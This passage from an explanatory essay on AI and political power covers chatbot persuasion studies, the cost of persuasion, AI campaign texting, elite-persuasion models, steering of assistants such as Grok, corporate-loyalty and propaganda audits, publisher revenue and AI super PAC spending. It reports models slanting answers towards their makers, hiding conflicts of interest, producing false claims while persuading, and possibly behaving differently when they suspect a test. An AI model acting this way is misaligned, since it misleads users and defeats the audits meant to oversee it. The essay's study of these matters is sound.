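| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

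In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21 pence, more than three times as much. But £1 is a small sum, and people may be much more careful with their salaries than with a bonus they have just received.

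The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations just before people vote, when others are also competing for their attention.

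### More claims, and more false ones

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, a model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

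The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In fact-checks, 81% of claims in the 2025 study were rated accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised giving information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

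The falsehoods probably added little to the persuasion, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce dozens of facts may make false claims because it runs out of good ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Voters are therefore a weak check on a campaign whose chatbot misleads them.

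Giving people large amounts of information can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that answered their particular evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others in which models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a dialogue informs or misleads depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. Committed believers also have to agree to the conversation.

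### What a richer campaign can buy

A bigger model gives only a modest advantage in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times as much adds 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Newer models may be more persuasive overall, but most campaigns can rent them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from late 2025 outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though by different amounts.

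Special training increases persuasiveness more, and small organisations can do some of it. The 2025 team built a second model (a reward model) to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

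That result is less egalitarian than it sounds. The reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured. Collecting that many would cost about $135,000 at another study's price of $2.39 per conversation, which a national party could easily afford but a residents' association could not. A large campaign could also keep improving its chatbot with the transcripts it gathers, though it would still need to find out which conversations had persuaded people.

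### The price of a changed mind

The largest expense in persuading people with chatbots is getting them to talk to one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in estimating that cost. Its two experiments, with 10,417 people, found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Five weeks after people talked to a chatbot or watched a video, the share who supported letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay was about 5 percentage points higher.

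The cost of persuading one person is then

cost of one contact ÷ (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it)

A video advertisement cost about 5 cents per viewing in the 2024 election. Survey participants have to watch it, but people at home can look away, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain at home. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which gives a cost of $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

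For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. They recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 payment, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The last column below shows every figure recalculated with the experts' median of 14%.

| Method | Cost of one contact | Published cost per person persuaded | Cost if 14% of the effect survives |
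|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid participants from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, participants from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The published finding that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends on treating the two methods very differently. Some difference is fair, because people who type replies are paying attention. But if advertisements keep 14% of their effect, chatbots at $3.68 a conversation would have to persuade about half of participants to match them on cost, and even the best chatbots of 2026 persuade far fewer.

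The cost of canvassing is harder to compare. As an invented example, if a canvasser earns $20 an hour and has four real conversations in that time, each conversation costs $5. That comes to $100 per person persuaded if canvassing works as well as the chatbot did in the survey. The AI's side of a conversation cost Chen and colleagues only about 5 cents, so AI removes almost all of the cost of talking, but much less of the cost of finding someone who will listen. Canvassing may cost far more than $100 per person persuaded, since a 2018 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact in general elections persuades very few people.

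These figures measure opinions on one policy, so none of them is strictly the price of a vote. A voter can change her mind about college fees and still support the same party.

The number of willing listeners is also limited. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade roughly 5,500. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. At the prices they paid, this would cost around $4 million, which only a well-funded campaign could spend. Those 57,000 people could decide a close presidential election if they lived in the right states. But spending ten times as much wouldn't persuade ten times as many people, because half of American adults would already have seen the advertisement.

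### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns for the 2026 American midterm elections tried using AI to text voters. A person usually wrote and sent the first text, and an AI took over if the voter replied. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people answered, and 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). He later told CBS News that his firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

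That is about one conversation for every 86 texts. If each conversation had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the 35,000 conversations would have persuaded about 1,750 people across all the firm's campaigns. The true number could be lower, because people who answer a candidate's texts may already like the candidate. Santalucia also sells the service, and his figures measure replies rather than changed votes, so they can't establish whether the texts affected any result.

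The early users also don't divide simply by wealth. Republicans adopted the technology faster than Democrats, according to experts cited by KERA News. But CBS News described Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance in a strongly Republican West Virginia district, who used AI to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that cheap chatbots let poorer campaigns do what once took large budgets and staffs. Chatbots do save a candidate from finding hundreds of volunteers, but she still needs voters' phone numbers and money to send the texts, and a rival with more of both can start more conversations.

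### When both sides have the same tool

If two campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were persuasive whether they argued for Trump or Harris, so the technology doesn't inherently favour one side. But hardly anyone has tested what happens when a voter hears from both sides, and many voters would hear only from the campaign that could afford to reach them.

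Even if every campaign had equal access to AI models, the companies supplying them would still have some power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could favour one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for. Open-weight models limit this power, since a small one with the right training came close to matching the most persuasive models of its time. A campaign that its supplier turned away could switch to an open-weight model and lose a few points of persuasion, which matters less than losing its list of phone numbers.

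### Rulers who can choose public opinion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what those in power would do if persuasion became so cheap that these limits hardly mattered. In the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change from year to year. It can enact a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. It can shift public opinion, but each additional percentage point costs more than the last.

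As an illustration, suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, and moving a share *x* of the public costs *kx*². If *k* is 25, moving 20% of the public costs 25 × 0.2² = 1, so the elite would move at most 20% to win a single decision. If 65% of people oppose its policy, it moves 15% of the public to reach an even split, at a cost of 0.56. If 90% oppose the policy, it would have to move 40% at a cost of 4, so the public gets its way. If AI then cuts *k* to 4, moving 40% costs only 0.64, and the elite can overcome even that majority.

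The elite stops at an even split because an evenly divided public is the easiest to steer. It may want the opposite policy next year, and at 50% support it can get either policy without paying for more persuasion. A single elite therefore never pushes opinion towards consensus, and cheaper persuasion makes opinion reach the even split sooner. Kunievsky calls this polarisation, although his model measures only how evenly people are divided, not how much they dislike each other.

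The result changes when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, because the successor can easily win over an evenly divided public. The elite in office may therefore prefer to push support for its policy up to 70%, where reversing it would cost the rival as much as a win is worth. As persuasion gets cheaper, the majority needed for safety grows. It reaches 90% when the cost parameter *k* is 6.25. Once *k* falls below 4, winning back even a unanimous public costs less than a win is worth, so no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, low costs bring opinion back to an even split.

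This result is troubling for pluralists, who count on rivals to keep power divided. The two rival elites in the model do divide power, and each stops the other from ruling permanently. But when persuasion is very cheap, whichever elite holds office gets the policy it wants, and the need for majority support no longer restrains it, which leaves ordinary people with very little power.

Two of the model's assumptions make this outcome look easier than it would be. In the model, only the elite in office can move opinion, whereas a real opposition argues back at the same time. Opinion in the model also stays where the elite puts it until someone pays to move it again. In the 2026 experiments, about 85% of the AI's effect disappeared within five to ten months, so a real ruler would have to keep persuading the same people. That would be very expensive for anyone who had to buy each conversation,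 but much cheaper for a company whose assistant those people already consulted every day.

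## Do a few AI companies come to control what people read?

A company that runs a popular assistant could sway users without arguing with them. It could leave out a source or describe a scandal a little more kindly, and most users would never know. The power this gives the company depends on how many people rely on the assistant's answers and how easily outsiders could detect a slant in them.

### How many people ask

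The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual Digital News Report survey, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year. Only 1% of people called AI their main source. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 54% used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television, and 51% used news organisations' own sites and apps. Press Gazette noted that the use of chatbots for news wasn't rising in Britain and the United States.

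These figures cover people who open a chatbot. Many others read AI-written answers because a search engine puts them at the top of the page. When Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, 58% made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary, though many of those searches presumably had nothing to do with news.

Voters also consult chatbots about elections. Britain's AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election. This implies that only about 40% of eligible voters used chatbots, so the 13% could grow considerably just from more people using them.

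Most political questions are more mundane. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in real conversations, 89.5% of people's political messages were for seeking information, writing or handling documents. Someone who asks how to appeal against a tax decision also depends on the answer, even if it never affects her vote.

### From training data to an answer

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web, so views common in that text tend to reappear in its answers. Later training rewards some kinds of answer over others, which influences the model's tone and what it refuses to discuss. With each question, the model also receives a system prompt, instructions from the company that users normally don't see. If the question needs recent information, the model searches the web and reads a few of the pages it finds.

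| Stage | Who can change it | How outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company, and anyone who publishes enough text | By searching open datasets, since companies keep their own secret |
| Later training | The company | By comparing large numbers of answers |
| System prompt | The company, sometimes through a single employee | By reading it, if the company publishes it or the model will repeat it |
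| Search and ranking | The company, its search provider and the owners of websites | By checking which sources the assistant lists, though not which ones it passed over |

### Grok in 2025

The best-documented cases of steering involve Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's xAI built into his social network, X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and saw in its displayed reasoning an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Czopek (2025) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI, and that the company removed the instruction.

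Early on 14 May, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt again. Grok then began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour the same day. xAI called the change unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it bypassed xAI's existing review process. It also reports that xAI promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few large AI companies to publish theirs.

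In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and the company temporarily took it offline. The next version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (Willison 2025, *Grok*). He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

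Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to look for Musk's views. He guessed that Grok did so when asked for its own view because it had learned that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to ignore what Musk believed. If that explanation is right, an owner can influence an assistant's answers without asking anyone to change them.

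Outsiders quickly noticed all of these problems, but they were obvious ones. A subtler one may have lasted longer. The Decoder reported that in tests in April, Grok still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Later training could explain this, but nobody outside the company could check.

### How models describe their makers

Finding a small bias takes many more questions than one user would ask. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them. They asked the models, among other things, to assess whether a story was accurate and how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

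A model's kind answer about its own company's scandal doesn't by itself show bias, because the company's scandals might be milder than its rivals'. Suppose a company's models score 10 points higher on its own scandals than on other companies' scandals, but other companies' models also score 4 points higher on the first company's scandals. Only the remaining 6 points would suggest bias. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this kind of adjustment for every story and every model.

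A loyalty score of 1 means that a model is entirely favourable about its own maker and entirely unfavourable about the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were indistinguishable from zero. In one of the most extreme answers, Grok 4.3 discussed a blog post about Grok's tendency to consult Musk's posts and recommended that the user not change how he dealt with xAI.

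A bias of 0.04 is far too small to notice in a single conversation, but it could still affect a company's reputation if millions of people got slightly kinder answers about that company. Nobody necessarily ordered the bias, since telling a model in its system prompt which company made it might be enough. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a different company's product, and the models then preferred that company. Finke and Casper also consider deliberate training as a possible cause, and point out that Anthropic, in its published principles, asks its Claude models both to be even-handed and to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation.

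Another audit, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), used questions that an ordinary investor might ask. It had models estimate the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst and varied only the company in which the user planned to invest. Claude models estimated a lower chance when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies.

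In Finke and Casper's audit, the newest model from each of the four companies whose models showed bias was the least biased. This may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, Claude models wrote that the user might be testing them, for instance with an invented story about Anthropic.

An owner's politics could matter more than a company's vanity. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its slant may reach people who have never opened it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compared articles on members of governments and found Grokipedia more favorable to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less so to social liberals.

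Musk had accused Wikipedia and rival chatbots of leaning left, and there is some evidence that the chatbots do. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found that language models generally favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, and Western companies over others. A competitor with the opposite slant, which a pluralist could welcome, helps readers only if they consult both or at least know which way each leans.

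### Governments in the training data

A government can influence an assistant's answers without owning the company or giving it orders. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open training dataset called CulturaX for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for publication. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such text. That is 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still leave most of the material in.

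To test how this text affects a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on 64,000 articles changed its description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models were trained on, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in different languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then had nine research assistants judge the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer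 to the Chinese-language question only about half the time. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models also tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free.

People who write in Chinese might favour their government for reasons unrelated to propaganda. In the experiment with Llama 2, extra training on ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, though less so than training on propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and they think the influence on models so far has been unintentional. But governments now have a reason to publish more propaganda in order to influence models.

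### What ranking did on X

Search and ranking determine which sources an assistant reads, and social networks have ranked what people read for much longer. The best evidence on the political effect of social networks' ranking is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026), though its data come from July to September 2023. The researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. One was a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In the other, X's algorithm chose and ordered the posts.

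Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties did not change. These estimates come from about 1,200 people, and several are only just statistically significant.

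People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

The experiment shows that ranking can change political opinions without anyone arguing with the reader. It doesn't show that Musk steered the feed. He already owned X in 2023, but an earlier study found that its algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company. As Finke and Casper note, Musk has since reported that Grok reads every post on X to decide what to recommend, so the same model now answers users' questions and chooses what they see.

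### The price of silence from an assistant

In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, hiding a scandal is expensive when many outlets could publish it, because the government must pay each one what it would earn by publishing the story alone. A market with four popular assistants might therefore look easy to capture, and it might be even easier than the model suggests, because an assistant's owner earns very little from a scoop. A newspaper can sell extra copies, but most people who pay a monthly fee for an assistant wouldn't pay more because it told them about one scandal.

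The owner has more to fear from exposure. In an invented example, an honest answer about a scandal is worth $100,000 to each of four companies, and getting caught hiding it would cost each one $200 million in lost customers. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, each company would need a payment of at least $100.1 million to take the risk, so silencing all four would cost about $400 million. If the chance is 1%, the total falls to $8.4 million. Adding a fifth company would raise the total by only a quarter, while increasing the chance of getting caught from 1% to 50% would raise it almost fiftyfold.

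Anyone can test an assistant by asking it questions, which makes interference much easier to detect than it was in Peru, where Vladimiro Montesinos could read a channel's news before viewers saw it. Users can also switch to another assistant. Because assistants mostly repeat what others have published, an original article remains available even if every assistant omits it.

Each of these protections has a gap. The Grok incidents suggest that crude steering is likely to be caught, but Finke and Casper needed a large experiment to find subtle steering. A user has no reason to switch assistants if she doesn't know that hers is biased, and the X experiment suggests that her opinions may not change back after she leaves. Answers are also private, so a person who learns of an abuse from her assistant doesn't know whether her neighbour got the same answer. People who watched the Montesinos video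 on Channel N knew that others had seen it too, which helped them act together.

The model also assumes that the person with something to hide must pay someone else to hide it. If the scandal concerns the AI company itself, the company can hide it without paying anyone, though it still risks exposure.

### What publishers lose

AI assistants can repeat the news only if someone can afford to report it. Most online publishers earn money from visits to their sites, and Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that fewer people visit when they see an AI summary. In nearly 69,000 searches, people clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time when a summary appeared and 15% when it didn't, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They rarely clicked on the sources in the summary. Pew observed people's normal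 searches rather than assigning summaries at random, so part of the gap may come from differences in what people searched for.

Later traffic data are consistent with this. Chartbeat, which measures readership for publishers, found that visits to news sites from Google searches fell by about a third worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. AI summaries are unlikely to be the only cause, since Google also changes its rankings and people are moving to video. Google leaves summaries out of some searches about breaking news, so they probably harm background articles more than the latest headlines.

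People who use chatbots for news may click through to sources more often than some coverage implies. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they click through always or often, which is roughly four in nine users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts that 4% with the 44% of users who trust AI news, even though the 4% is a share of all respondents. These clicks are self-reported, and Pew's tracking of actual clicks gives reason to doubt the reports.

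Figures on lost revenue are harder to find, and many come from companies in dispute with Google. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, claimed in a 2025 lawsuit that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak.

Investigative reporting is especially vulnerable to cuts because it costs a lot and attracts few extra readers for the money. Suppose a regional newspaper earns $10 million a year from its website and gets 40% of its visitors from searches. If it loses a third of those visitors and earns the same from each one who remains, its revenue falls by about $1.3 million, enough to fund two investigative teams at $600,000 each. Many papers cut such teams long before chatbots existed, because advertisers had moved to Google and Facebook. AI summaries now threaten some of the remaining income.

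Some publishers have replaced part of their lost income by selling their articles to AI companies. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Small local papers have much less to sell. These deals also make news organisations financially dependent on companies their reporters should be investigating, and payment is a classic means of media capture.

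Publishers can protect themselves by charging readers or blocking the programs that collect text for AI, but then less of their work reaches the models. Waight and colleagues observe that state-owned outlets face less financial pressure and often leave their articles free. If independent newspapers close or put their articles behind paywalls, governments and companies that can afford to give text away will supply a larger share of the text that assistants learn from.

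### Checking claims and finding abuses

When nobody is trying to mislead them, people seem to learn about politics roughly as well from chatbots as from search engines. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*), participants judged true and false claims about subjects such as immigration and vaccines, then researched some of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups learned about equally well.

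Chatbots may do worse on the details of a particular election. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* tested five services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found them unreliable. One of the five was Replika, which people mainly use for companionship. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because the web has much more text about vaccines than about a candidate for a Scottish constituency.

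People also use assistants to check what others tell them. On X, they tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who used chatbots for news had asked one to judge a source's reliability. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, so assistants may help most where other checks are weak. But Waight and colleagues' findings are also most worrying in those places, because a Turkish reader who checks a story in Turkish may get an answer that leans towards the government. The reader might do better to ask in English.

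Journalists have used AI to find abuses they would probably have missed otherwise. Two Chicago nonprofits, the Invisible Institute and City Bureau, won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024 for investigating how the police handled missing-person cases. They had trained software to search thousands of police misconduct files for relevant complaints. The New York Times trained a model to look for the craters of 2,000-pound bombs in satellite images of southern Gaza, and reporters checked what it found.

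These tools make it much easier to find evidence that already exists in files or images. They don't persuade a frightened bookkeeper to hand over a video, or pay for lawyers when a company sues. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that examined the expense claims of members of Congress and posted suspicious ones on Twitter. Because Brazil publishes the receipts, Rosie could check far more of them than a newsroom could, but its creators couldn't force politicians to repay the money.

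## Does the AI industry's money buy political outcomes?

Wealth from AI can also pay for older forms of influence, such as political advertisements and lobbyists. People and companies with a stake in AI spent heavily on congressional elections for the first time in the 2026 midterms. They disagreed about regulation, so two networks spent tens of millions of dollars, partly against each other.

### Who paid and what they wanted

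Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts, but they must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. Nonprofits that campaign on issues usually don't have to name their donors, so money that reaches a super PAC through a nonprofit can be hard to trace.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state AI laws. According to NOTUS, attempts to limit those laws failed twice in Congress that year. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic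 races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones.

Public First wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it to oppose Leading the Future. It also has a separate committee for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Scripps News reported that Anthropic itself had given half of the $80 million that the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised.

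Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not pay for election work, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). But a nonprofit can use such a gift to cover its other costs and spend more of its other donations on elections. By the end of September, the nonprofit Public First Action had supplied about three quarters of the $20.7 million raised by Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic committee, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Voters could see the nonprofit's contributions to the committee but could not see who had funded the nonprofit.

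Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

### Why the totals differ

News reports gave very different totals for the two networks, mostly because they counted different things.

| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First |
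|---|---|---|
| Money the group said it had raised or had pledged | $140 million | $80 million |
| Money spent on the midterms, by the group's own account or in press totals | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates reported to the FEC | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |

The last row comes from the writer Molly White's tracker, which includes the page *Leading the Future* from Citation Needed. The tracker leaves out state elections, overheads and most issue advertising by nonprofits. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, a Californian running for Congress, but these two items explain only a small part of the gaps. Outsiders can't fully check the rest, especially Public First's $63 million.

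Pledges also inflate the first row. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that its lead committee received $50.3 million that year. The committee also gave $10 million to other political committees. Adding this to what those committees later spent on advertisements would count the same dollars twice.

Sataua takes the figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats from White's tracker, and it covers spending by all AI super PACs. The two networks spent about $61 million of it, and smaller groups presumably spent the rest. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, counted $237 million by June, but that is the total raised by 17 committees, including money they hadn't spent.

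### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher win rate may not mean that its support was more effective.

Suppose candidates in safe seats win 95% of the time and those in close races win half the time, whatever anyone spends. A fund that backs 40 safe candidates and 8 in close races should expect 42 of the 48 to win, and one that backs 6 safe candidates and 11 in close races should expect about 11 of the 17 to win. These invented numbers nearly reproduce both results, even though money has no effect in the example.

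Leading the Future did worse in close general elections. Candidates it backed lost in South Carolina, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st, and its best-known success in a close race was Jared Moskowitz's win in Florida. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Spending on a safe seat can still be worthwhile, because the dominant party's primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a fund that wants a good record can also pick candidates who are already ahead, so measuring the money's effect would require knowing how these candidates would have done without it.

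### The primary against Alex Bores

The largest fight was over New York's 12th district in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Alex Bores, a state Assembly member, had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier model safety. Leading the Future made him its first target, and Think Big spent $8.2 million against him.

His supporters in the AI industry spent more. Public First put its spending for Bores at about $15 million. HR NEWS (2026) cites FEC-based totals of $13.2 million, or $1.60 for every dollar Think Big spent. Bores still lost the June primary. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1%.

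Lasher also had support from outside the AI industry, so the result doesn't show that the smaller AI budget beat the larger one. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million promoting him. That and Think Big's spending on attacks total $18.2 million, more than Public First spent. Outside groups spent over $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of 2026.

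Think Big's spending may have lost Bores the four points he needed, or it may have helped him by making him famous as the industry's enemy. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Nobody can tell which effect was larger from a single race with nothing to compare it to.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores did not. A commentator quoted by Encode therefore suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores. The $8.2 million may not have produced a friendlier member of Congress, but it may have been well spent if the aim was to deter other legislators from writing AI laws.

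The victory also cost the network future donations. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The employees had leverage because OpenAI still depends on them, and automation could weaken that dependence.

### South Carolina and the dislike of AI

The industry spent more to support Darline Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Donald Trump had picked Graham, a Republican senator, to run in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a committee that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. White's tracker lists $5.2 million for Graham. The difference is probably the $374,286 that American Mission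 spent on Lindsey Graham in the June primary for the same seat, which Citation Needed records separately.

Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so many people read the result as a rejection of AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who used anger about data centres to win in several other states. There is good evidence that the anger was real. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But places that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centres than most.

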